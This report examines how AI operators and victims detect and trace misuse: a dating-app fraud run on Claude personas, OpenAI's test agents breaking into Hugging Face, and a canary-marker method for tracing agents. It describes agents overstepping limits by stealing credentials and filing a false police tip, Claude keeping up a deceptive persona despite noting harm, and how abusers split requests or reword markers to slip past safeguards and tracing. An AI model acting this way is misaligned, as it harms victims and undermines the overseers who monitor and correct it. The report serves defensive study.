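The researchers did not check which blocked domains were dangerous, so their figures cannot show whether the longest list protected more people or just blocked more harmless domains. The lists make it hard to find out why a domain was included. In one case, one list's maintainer kept blocking a popular domain while another's made sure it stayed accessible.

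Magnusson describes a 2021 study by Fejrskov and colleagues of what users did after the lookup. Only a tiny share of lookups matched a blocklist, and few of these led to a connection. Many of the connections that a block would have stopped were potentially harmless, for instance because the server hosted both legitimate and malicious sites.

### Why companies share so little

#### Free-riding

A company that contributes to an exchange spends staff time and takes some risk, while most of the benefit goes to others. It can save money by using other members' data and contributing nothing, which economists call free-riding. Companies also have little evidence to help them justify the expense. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016), in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, noted that few researchers had tried to quantify the benefits of sharing.

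In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026), Galloway, Chang and colleagues measured how many security vendors pass on what they find. They sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 vendors. Each program contacted a unique web address when run, so the researchers could follow the program and its address from one company to the next. About two thirds of the vendors ran the programs, but only 17% shared what they had extracted. Four vendors collected and redistributed much of the data, and only two of the 30 helped get the domains suspended.

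The 17% figure may be somewhat too low. The researchers could see when another company visited an address or when the address appeared on a list they monitored, but not when a company received the address and only stored it.

One remedy is to limit membership. Sector centres and private groups admit companies that know each other, so members can notice who never contributes. This seems to work for some. The head of a threat team at an oil and gas company said in an interview for *A different cup of TI?* that the sector's network often had information before paid vendors did. However, a small group sees fewer attacks, and its data does not protect anyone outside it.

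Payment is another remedy. It rewards vendors for collecting data but also gives them a reason to keep the data exclusive. Vendors vet their customers, partly to keep attackers from learning what the vendors have detected.

Companies have cooperated most readily on single, urgent problems. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri et al., 2017) cites the Conficker Working Group, through which registries blocked the domain names criminals needed to control a large network of infected computers. Everyday sharing is less focused. An average internet or hosting provider can receive thousands of abuse notices, and acting on them is largely voluntary.

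#### Delay

Vendors in Galloway and colleagues' experiment usually extracted the indicators within seconds, but some took hours or days to share them. With these delays, blocking or suspending an address took up to 20% longer. That effect is modest compared with the one-month gap between the two paid feeds, perhaps because automated systems handled the planted programs while analysts had to investigate real attackers.

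The main attempt to speed up these exchanges uses two standards, STIX and TAXII. STIX is a common format for threat data and TAXII is a method for sending it, so one company's software can pass an indicator to another's without anyone retyping it. According to *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026), companies have adopted the standards unevenly because the standards are complex. The paper cites an analysis of about six million STIX records, of which almost 38% were largely redundant.

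Old data can also remain on a list even when new data arrives faster. Thomas and colleagues advise exchanges to set explicit expiry dates for IP addresses. Several of the lists Li and colleagues studied removed addresses after 30 days and one after 90, although most of the addresses in Google's data were abusive for only one day. Rules that describe malicious files age more slowly, but a typical public collection of them had gone 782 days without an update.

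#### Withheld context

Recipients often cannot tell from an indicator alone how to respond. Li and colleagues found many entries on ThreatExchange with no description beyond "malicious" or "suspicious". A bank might want to block an address that steals passwords but only monitor one that scans for weak points, and these labels do not distinguish the two. STIX does not solve this, because it standardises the format of the data more than the meaning of the labels.

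Companies often leave context out of the threat data they share to protect private information. When Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations, 17 said the risk of exposing personal or company information made sharing difficult. Thirteen had trouble separating signs of an attack from ordinary activity in their logs, and seven had trouble converting data into the formats that different channels require. The sample was small and participants chose from a list of possible problems, but privacy was still the most common choice by a clear margin.

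Companies usually remove names, internal addresses and similar details from threat data before sharing it. This takes judgement, because the name of a victim's computer can look exactly like the name of an attacker's server, which recipients need. Leaving in too much can expose the victim and break privacy law, but the report is useless if too much is removed.

Vasan and colleagues tested whether AI models could remove details about victims from threat reports before companies share them. They inserted details of a victim organisation into published reports of real attacks and asked three models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to remove those details. When the instructions put privacy first, the models found nearly every planted detail but also removed more of the general description of the victim. The models could not judge which details recipients would need, so the researchers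 conclude that an analyst still has to review the result.

Law and technology can also make it less risky for companies to share more threat data. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection for sharing such data under certain conditions. *SeCTIS* (2024) reviews systems that let only authorised people read the sensitive parts of a record as it moves between companies. These controls let a company give details to partners it trusts, but everyone else still has to decide how to treat an address without those details.

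## A dating-app fraud run on several AI providers

Companies that share an address or a domain often leave out the context that a recipient needs to interpret it. In the fraud that Anthropic calls GTG-15001, nobody had the full context to share, because the victims, the app stores and several AI companies each held part of the evidence. The victims also had no reason to contact an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic rarely say how they first learned of an abuser, and they credit a victim's report in none of the 67 published cases counted below.

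### How the fraud worked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an app studio in China that used Anthropic's model Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 500 per persona.

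About three in four profiles in the apps were Claude personas, and the rest belonged to real people. Users used up an allowance by matching and messaging and could refill it with in-app coins, so the studio had an incentive to keep every conversation going.

The studio recruited gig workers for things Claude could not do, such as making live video calls and following users on social media. When a worker chatted with a user, another company's smaller model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. That model also scored faces for attractiveness and screened photos and voice recordings, while a third model made profile pictures. The studio paid workers for each message, video call and follow.

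Claude's system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before a conversation starts, contained instructions never to disclose that Claude was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead the user through a fixed sequence of stages. Other software generated fake likes and visitors, and kept track of users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

### What each party could see

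| Party | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| People using the apps | Profiles, messages, prices, video calls with workers | Which profiles were artificial, and whose models ran them |
| Claude, in one conversation | Instructions to play a character, and the user's messages | The apps' advertising, the payments, the other conversations |
| Other AI companies | Requests for short replies, image edits and photo checks | The conversations that Claude ran |
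| Apple and Google | The apps as they looked during review | Features that the studio hid during review |
| Anthropic | Instructions, messages and patterns across accounts | Most of what happened outside its service |

According to Anthropic, the system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single exchange. People who know they are talking to an AI character may well want it to stay in character. Here the same instructions were fraudulent because the studio's advertising told users that everyone was human, and Claude did not have that advertising.

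In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but Claude continued in persona. Software that checks a model's reasoning might have flagged these conversations. It would probably have missed most of the others, and might also have flagged distressed users of honest companion apps.

The studio deceived Apple and Google with a form of cloaking, the technique that phishing sites use against crawlers. One component changed the interface only while a store was reviewing the app. The studio also varied the names in its code so the stores' similarity checks would not link the apps. It could also keep reviewers from seeing an in-app browser that sent payments to outside processors.

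Other fraudsters have revealed far more to the AI operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a partly automated romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers pasted victims' messages into ChatGPT and had it write daily reports with a "kill" value for each victim, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A single conversation could expose this operation, whereas exposing GTG-15001 required someone to connect many accounts or learn what the apps promised.

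### What a victim could have reported

A dating app normally handles complaints about its members, but here the app's owner was the fraudster. If a user had complained that a profile seemed automated, the studio would only have learned which users to be careful with. Victims could also have complained to Apple or Google, their bank, the police or a consumer organisation, any of which might have acted against an app or a payment. But victims could not have told them which AI company was involved.

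Many victims may not have known there was anything to report, since they received the chats they paid for. Even people who fall for a more obvious deception seldom report it, as Lain and colleagues' phishing experiment showed.

The studio's many personas and apps would also have scattered any complaints. If 1% of the 25,000 users had complained, there would have been 250 complaints, or about 12 for each of 20 apps, divided again among app stores, banks and police forces. Each persona talked to about five people on average, so a service that grouped complaints by profile would have found almost nothing. Grouping them by the app's publisher or payment processor would have worked better, because these are harder to change than a profile.

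A victim would probably help an AI operator most by sending the exact wording of several messages and the times they arrived. If the operator stores its model's answers, it could search for the text and find the account that requested it. The search would fail if another company's model wrote the messages, as happened in this case with many of the gig workers' replies, or if the customer used a service that does not retain data. In another case in the same report, a platform serving virus researchers used such a service to hide its content from Anthropic.

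#### People who ask a chatbot about a scam

AI operators also receive something close to a victim report when people ask a chatbot whether a message is a scam. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that people use ChatGPT this way millions of times a month. For every scam operation in the report, the company saw ChatGPT help people identify the scam correctly. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams, but does not explain how it made the estimate.

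When these users paste in a suspicious message, they unintentionally give OpenAI text that it could compare with what scammers have generated, even if they never file a report. OpenAI does not say that it finds scammers this way, and doing so would mean using people's private questions for a purpose they may not expect. The method would also miss victims who suspect nothing, probably including many users of the dating apps.

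Sometimes a scam reaches investigators directly. One group in the October report sent bulk text messages to US phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. The messages led to WhatsApp groups in which an "investment expert" and several enthusiastic investors discussed trading. OpenAI could see that the scammers had translated the entire conversation from Chinese in a single block, although to a target it looked like a lively group.

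#### False reports

After WhatsApp banned those groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. This was plausible because false reporting is a real tactic. In the February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit status reports on campaigns against dissidents. In one campaign, operators reportedly posted abuse at a dissident on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints against his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone filed the complaints, but X had restricted his account.

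The same user suggested that some false reports came with AI-generated screenshots as evidence, which weakens *PhishTime*'s argument that asking for evidence helps filter out false reports. Anthropic found similar plans on its own service. One Chinese operation planned to mass-report Uyghur journalists abroad, and an Iranian group used Claude to build a bot that filed mass reports on Telegram.

An AI operator can reject false reports more easily than a social network can, because it can compare the accusation with the account's own requests. A forged screenshot of a chat proves little if the operator has the real chat. This protection is weaker if the operator doesn't store the accused customer's data, or if someone has stolen the customer's API key and misused the account.

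### How OpenAI and Anthropic learn of misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company identifies suspicious activity: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The list does not include user reports, although Anthropic accepts them.

Published case studies give a rough idea of how often each source matters. Besides the reports already mentioned, the count below includes two from OpenAI: the June 2025 *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which has the same title as the October report, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). A case counts as internal only if the company credits its own detection systems or investigations. If the company says only "we detected", the case counts as not stated, because the phrase doesn't reveal what drew the company's attention.

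| Report | Cases counted | Outside tip | Internal | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 8 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 43 | 2 | 12 | 29 |
| Total | 67 | 4 | 13 | 50 |

GTG-15001 is among the 50 cases with no stated source. Anthropic says the vast majority of the studio's accounts belonged to networks of proxy services, which resell access to AI models. It also says it often disrupts such accounts through general checks for account abuse. Anthropic may therefore have found the studio as a customer of suspicious resellers before it knew about the dating apps.

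Three quarters of the cases have no stated source, so the table cannot show that internal detection finds more abuse than outside tips do. A company might omit a partner's help to protect the partner, or its own methods to keep abusers from learning them. "Internal investigations", the phrase Anthropic uses most often, describes who did the work but not what started it. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, and both companies published other reports in 2025 that the table does not include.

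The four outside tips do have something in common. All of them concerned influence operations, which are covert attempts to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind them:

- Meta gave OpenAI two leads, one about a Chinese operation that posted on both sides of American political disputes and one about a Russian operation in Africa.
- OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator in Kenya.
- All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

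Influence operations have to publish their material, so social networks, journalists and researchers can find it. The Philippine news site *Philstar* independently found part of a Chinese network on X that had kept running after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. Fraud in private chats leaves much less for outsiders to find, and people who are still writing malware have no victims yet to report them.

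#### Misuse with no victims yet

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. 560 of them (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. Most of this work happens before or without contact with a victim, so victims' reports could hardly have exposed it.

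The researchers also gave each account a risk score based on the person behind it, how much the model helped, and the actual or potential damage. They added these three components because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

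The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this increase, so it doesn't necessarily mean that misuse became more dangerous. They also included only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques, which may over-represent people who used Claude at length. The sample cannot show how many abusers Anthropic missed or how many innocent customers it banned.

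The most useful finding for detection is that the number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). The most dangerous group in the study used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Unlike those accounts, it had Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human involvement, which can be seen only by examining the whole sequence.

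Abusers try to break up such sequences. One Russian-speaking malware developer registered ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account. OpenAI still found the accounts through its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" and worked with the site hosting the malware to remove it. Anthropic had less success with an Iranian developer. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into small tasks across sessions.

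### What appeals show about wrongful bans

If operators find most abusers themselves, their mistakes also mostly affect their own customers. Anthropic reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. People appealed about 3.5% of the bans, and if Anthropic decided all the appeals, it reversed about 10.6% of the bans it reconsidered.

The minimum error rate of 0.4% assumes that Anthropic wrongly banned no one else. If the people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the rate would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because someone who controls thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal each one. But it cannot be ruled out, because an innocent person who rarely uses the service might open an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

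Throwaway accounts can also make the error rate look lower than it is for ordinary customers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million of the 11.4 million bans hit accounts that fraudsters had created in bulk, and that all 42,000 reversals were among the other 1.4 million. Then 3% of the bans in that smaller group would have been wrong, about eight times the overall rate. Publishing bans by reason, with appeals and reversals for each, would allow a much better estimate.

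The outcome of an appeal doesn't prove whether the user was guilty. Anthropic decides the appeals itself, and it may lack the information that would clear someone. It can require people to verify their identity after signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail the check. A legitimate customer who refuses to provide identity documents may therefore be banned, and the ban would probably look correct in the company's records.

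Criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Blocking a stolen key is correct if the aim is to stop an attack, but it also cuts off the owner, who broke no rule. If the owner gets a new key instead of appealing, the appeal figures may not include the interruption.

To measure wrongful bans properly, an operator would need to take a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and have reviewers re-examine them without knowing the original decision. In a sample of 1,000 bans with a true error rate of 1%, reviewers would expect to find about ten mistakes, enough for a rough estimate. They would still miss cases in which the evidence itself is misleading, such as a stolen key whose owner has not noticed the theft.

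### An influence operation found at both Anthropic and OpenAI

An AI operator can also learn about its own customers from another operator's published report. In 2024, OpenAI banned an influence operation it called "A2Z". In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation on its service, apparently the network for hire described in its first threat report that March. OpenAI recognised it as the same actor and credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection.

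In some ways the report worked like an entry on a shared list, since it let one company match another's abuser with one of its own. But OpenAI had already banned the accounts it knew of, and OpenAI does not mention finding new ones as a result. It did learn that the actor used more than one company's models, so its own ban had not been enough to end the operation.

Public reports have some advantages over lists of indicators. They are free to everyone, including small AI operators that don't belong to an exchange, and they describe how an abuser behaves, which may stay the same when addresses and accounts change. But someone has to read them and recognise similar behaviour, and they usually appear months after the event. Anthropic observed the IP address that the dating-app studio used to send its requests in April and published it in September. Anthropic had also given details directly to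 Apple, Google and other AI companies, which could have acted on them before the report came out.

Abusers can read public reports too, so a detailed description of how a company caught someone could teach others what to change. OpenAI found scammers and propagandists removing long dashes from ChatGPT's text after people online began to treat the dashes as a sign of AI writing.

A single indicator can sometimes connect an account with public research. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described phishing by Chinese-speaking hackers, and OpenAI found that at least one email address reportedly used for the phishing had also been used to register a ChatGPT account. Innocent people are much less likely to share an email address with a hacker than an IP address, so the match was strong evidence. The hackers could have avoided the match by registering with a new address.

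A private tip helped in the Kenyan case. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's service after an earlier ban. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordinated posting in Kenya and found an account that had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments. The same person also advertised shops this way. Anthropic banned the account and built a detection method based on this behaviour, which would still work if the operator came back with a new email address.

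## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the tracing of AI agents to accounts

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, and the test went wrong. The attack was not misuse by a customer, but it is a rare case in which the victim and the AI operator have both published what they knew and when. They describe how they found out that they were investigating the same attack. An operator would have to do the same kind of matching if a customer's agent had caused the harm.

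### What each company knew

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test so that it could measure the most its models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and an unreleased research model. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into part of its systems | Does not notice |
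| July 16 | Publishes a post about the intrusion | Learns of the intrusion, but not of its own role |
| July 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | | Gets an alert about unusual activity in its own network and starts stopping the test |
| July 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to replace them |
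| July 21 | | Discloses its role publicly |

By July 16, Hugging Face had used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, and within hours it could reconstruct the attack and list the credentials (passwords and secret keys) that the agents had touched. It still did not know which model was behind the agents. It thought someone might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model, or might be using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Hugging Face's chief executive later said that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agents were so sophisticated. The company's public post included no addresses, hostnames or other indicators that an AI operator could have looked for in its logs.

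Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. An operator that banned accounts for blocked requests alone, or shared them with other companies as suspicious, would have wrongly treated Hugging Face, the victim, as an attacker.

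### How the two companies made the link

After the alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff found that the agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account on an outside storage service. According to Willison's (2026) write-up of a conference talk OpenAI gave about the incident, the company learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked because of the attack. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

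These three indicators differ in strength. Some of the credentials the agents used were already public, so another thief could have had them too. Someone else could also have used the storage account, because its password had leaked. The hostname pointed directly to OpenAI. Together, the three indicators made coincidence unlikely, and most entries on a shared blocklist provide weaker evidence than that.

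OpenAI's discovery depended partly on luck. The July 19 alert concerned other actions by agents inside OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Without those actions, OpenAI would have had less reason to look. The companies might have made the link earlier, since they were in contact on July 17. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether its staff recognised it. If Hugging Face had it by July 17, comparing indicators that day could have revealed the link three days earlier.

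### How long it took

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) appeared on July 25, before OpenAI had published a full timeline, and drew on interviews with people familiar with the investigation. It reported that at least a week passed after the first signs of trouble before OpenAI realised its agent was responsible. Staff found clues in internal logs on the weekend of July 18–19, but by the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them, Hugging Face had already called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

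OpenAI's August technical report supports the main point. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the report's main findings that the company did not know about the breach until a week afterwards. The clearest difference is over when the companies first communicated about the hack. Reuters put this at around July 20, but OpenAI says it wrote to Hugging Face on July 17. Both could be right if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's role.

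The link between the two companies came nine days after the intrusion began. Researchers traced similar activity back further. According to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. OpenAI confirms that agents used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users on May 26. Counting from that date would make the delay 55 days, but OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

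OpenAI says that the monitoring software it now uses, which examines models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but hard to assess, because OpenAI already knew what the software had to find and does not say how many false alarms the software raises. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced another alert to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

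### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Another agent caused a smaller incident on July 18. The Associated Press article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a murder.

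The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted.

The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but because of it nobody had a reason to ask where the tip came from. The police had the text of the tip, which Anthropic could have searched for in its logs, but they did not know that an AI had written it or which company to ask. Nobody intended a false report, but if many agents submitted tips like this, the people who read tips would find a smaller share of them genuine, as they would with deliberate false reports.

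Without help from a victim, an operator has to search very broadly to find such incidents. In a separate review of its tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which its models reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### Why a victim cannot trace an agent

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines the general problem, agent attribution, as determining who is responsible for an agent from an observed interaction with it. The victim sees the harm without knowing which account is behind it, while the AI operator can identify the account but does not see the harm. For example, if a customer misconfigures a price-monitoring agent so that it overwhelms an online shop with requests, the shop sees a flood of traffic, but the operator sees only an agent comparing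 prices, which is an ordinary use. The victims of the dating-app fraud were in the shop's position, except that they often did not even know they were dealing with an AI.

An email gives its recipient much more information about where it came from. Each mail server that handles a message adds a line to the header, the technical information sent with the text, giving the IP address of the machine that passed the message on. A spammer can forge the earlier lines but not the one that the recipient's own server adds, so the recipient can look up which company holds the address in that line and complain to it.

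A website also sees the IP address of an agent that visits it, but that address belongs to the machine running the agent's software or to a proxy. The model usually runs elsewhere, on the AI operator's machines, and the request doesn't have to identify the operator. Complaining to the company that hosts the agent's software may get that machine disconnected, but the customer can then rent another one and keep using the same AI account. Hugging Face found an OpenAI hostname only because OpenAI was running the agents itself. If a customer had run them, the hostname would probably not have appeared.

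Investigators can still trace an agent by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, as they do with human criminals. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for single incidents, but they worry that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents may cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them.

### Tracing an agent with a marker

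Their remedy is to put a distinctive marker (a "canary") into something the agent will read. The agent normally passes what it reads to its model, so the marker ends up in the operator's logs, next to the customer's account. The procedure has six steps:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as a police force or the abuse team of a large platform.
2. The authorised body places a marker where the agent will read it. If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the marker can go into the conversation. Otherwise the body has to predict where the agent will go next, for example which machine on a network it will scan, and plant the marker there with a trigger that records when the agent reads it.
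3. The body notes the time of reading and chooses a narrow window around it, wide enough to allow for processing delays and inaccurate clocks.
4. It sends the marker and the window to every participating AI operator, because it does not know whose model the agent uses.
5. Each operator searches its own logs for sessions in that window that contain the marker.
6. An operator that finds a match reviews it. It can then warn the customer, limit or suspend the account, or give the details to the authorised body through legal process.

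Suppose a fraudster's agent keeps writing to a pensioner. The authorised body replies in the pensioner's name and includes the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. If the agent reads the reply at 14:03, each operator has to search only a few minutes of its logs for that code. If the body has guessed wrongly about where the agent will go, nobody reads the code and the search finds nothing, but no innocent customer comes under suspicion.

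Chocron and colleagues also accept as a marker any sufficiently long text that the agent has read, even if nobody planted it on purpose, provided it is unique within the window. The stolen credentials in the Hugging Face case worked in much the same way, since the agents had collected them at Hugging Face and OpenAI then found them in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced the credentials, so it could in principle have sent the old ones to several AI operators and asked each to search for them. But no standard procedure existed for such a request.

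### How well exact markers work

Chocron and colleagues tested the method with agents that hold conversations, agents that collect web pages and agents that try to break into websites. When nobody was trying to evade detection, a search found every reference code the researchers had put into a conversation and every random code they had planted in the websites' responses. Getting the marker to the model was harder, because an agent's software often strips or summarises a web page first. The researchers tried 30 kinds of placement on web pages. Even when another model extracted the content, markers in each of the best eight placements reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time. Markers in file names and visible text survived better than those in hidden parts of a page.

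A customer who wants to avoid detection can filter out anything that looks like a code, but the agent then performs worse. The hacking agent solved 46% of its practice challenges without a filter, 27% with a filter that removed tracking codes in general and 9% with one that looked specifically for the researchers' markers, apparently because the filters also removed information it needed. A criminal could instead have another model reword everything the agent reads, which can destroy an exact code while keeping the meaning. Chocron and colleagues therefore recommend exact markers only for agents whose owners are not trying to hide.

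### Markers that survive rewording

Against a criminal who rewords everything, they use traits of the content as markers, such as a caller's mood or the layout and purpose of a web page. Many harmless sessions share any single trait, so the method relies on combinations. For conversations, the researchers drew up a list of 30 traits. The authorised body picks some of them at random, keeps the choice secret and works them into the conversation. The operator reports a match when

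number of chosen traits found in the session ≥ *m*

where *m* is a threshold set in advance. If the body picks five traits out of 30, there are 142,506 possible combinations. A criminal who knows the list but not the choice would have to remove 28 of the 30 traits to be certain of staying below a threshold of three.

The table shows the results with five chosen traits. "Reworded" means the criminal's software paraphrased everything without access to the list. "Targeted" means it had the list and rewrote every trait it found.

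| Agent | Threshold | Found, no evasion | Found, reworded | Found, targeted | Harmless sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Simple rewording hardly helps the criminal, but targeted rewriting defeats the method in most conversations, where each trait appears in only a few places. Choosing more traits helps: with nine, the operator still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted rewriting, which also doubled the length of the messages and removed about a quarter of the names and numbers in them. A scammer's agent will probably be less convincing without the victim's name or the sum they discussed.

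Criminals could also make their agent drop any conversation with enough of the listed traits. Because they do not know which traits the authorised body chose, they would have to count all 30, and many ordinary conversations contain several. At one strict setting, with nine traits and a threshold of six, the agent would have abandoned 84% of harmless conversations, so a scammer would lose most potential victims.

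These results come from favourable conditions. The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers did not search the logs of any real AI operator. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The rate of wrong matches for hacking was measured on only 150 harmless sessions, so one more or one fewer wrong match would change it by 0.7 percentage points.

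#### The number of wrong matches

The last column of the table matters most for innocent customers, because the operator is looking for one session among many. If 100,000 harmless conversations take place in the window, a search with a wrong-match rate of 1.5% returns about 1,500 of them along with the right one, so its precision is below 0.1%. The strict setting cuts wrong matches to 0.20%, or about 200 conversations, but finds the right one only 79% of the time. This is an extreme form of the base-rate problem that Axelsson described for intrusion alarms.

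Chocron and colleagues present the result as a ranked list for staff to review, not as proof. Reviewers could shorten the list considerably by reading the conversations, since the authorised body knows what the agent said to the victim. If the body can reach the agent three times, it could also repeat the search with new traits each time. If the errors are independent, fewer than one of the 100,000 harmless conversations would match all three times on average, while the right one would do so in about 90% of cases. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because a long conversation with many traits is more likely to match repeatedly.

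A random code hardly ever appears by chance, so exact markers produce almost no accidental matches. But a code on a public web page will match every agent that reads the page during the window, including a harmless shopping assistant. The authorised body therefore needs to put the code where only the suspect agent is likely to visit, or give each visitor a different code.

### Costs and privacy

Searching for exact markers takes little computing, because an operator only has to look through the sessions in the window and can divide the work among many machines. Finding traits takes more, since the operator must run a small classifier on each session or analyse the model's internal activity. Some operators already do something similar for safety monitoring. Staff time may cost more than the search, because someone has to design and place each marker, check whether the request is legitimate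 and review the matches.

The method protects privacy better in some ways than requiring every agent to identify itself. The operator does the searching, so the authorised body sees nothing from unrelated sessions, and ordinary customers do not have to register their agents. But it works only if the operator keeps customers' text for a while, which some customers pay to avoid. Keeping more text would also expose more of it to theft and to other government requests.

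The same technique could identify people who have done nothing wrong. A government could place a marker in a banned article and ask the operator which accounts' assistants had read it. Chocron and colleagues propose that operators accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate basis, limit how many each party can make, and keep records for auditors. These rules protect users only as far as the operator is willing and able to refuse abusive government requests.

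Correctly matching an agent to an account does not prove that the customer is to blame. Someone may have stolen the API key, the account may belong to a reseller, or an attacker may have hijacked the agent through text on a web page.

### When there is no log to search

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on machines that the agent's owner controls. In that case, no AI operator has a log, and the marker never leaves the owner's computer. They argue that most capable agents depend on hosted models, and that even criminals use hosted models because they are easier to run and more powerful. Open-weight models are still covered if a hosting company runs them for the customer. But Hugging Face's investigation shows that a company can run a capable open-weight model privately, and a criminal who expects to be traced has good reason to do the same.

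Another limit of planted markers is that they work only while the agent is still active and someone can reach it. The Hugging Face intrusion ended within three days, before the public knew about it. After that, only text the agents had already read, such as the stolen credentials, could have served as a marker.

When a search finds no match, the victim therefore cannot tell why, or whether asking more operators would help. The agent may run on a private machine, or its operator may not take part in the scheme or may already have deleted the text. The agent may also never have read the marker, or its software may have removed it.

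## Networks of fraudulent accounts and information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

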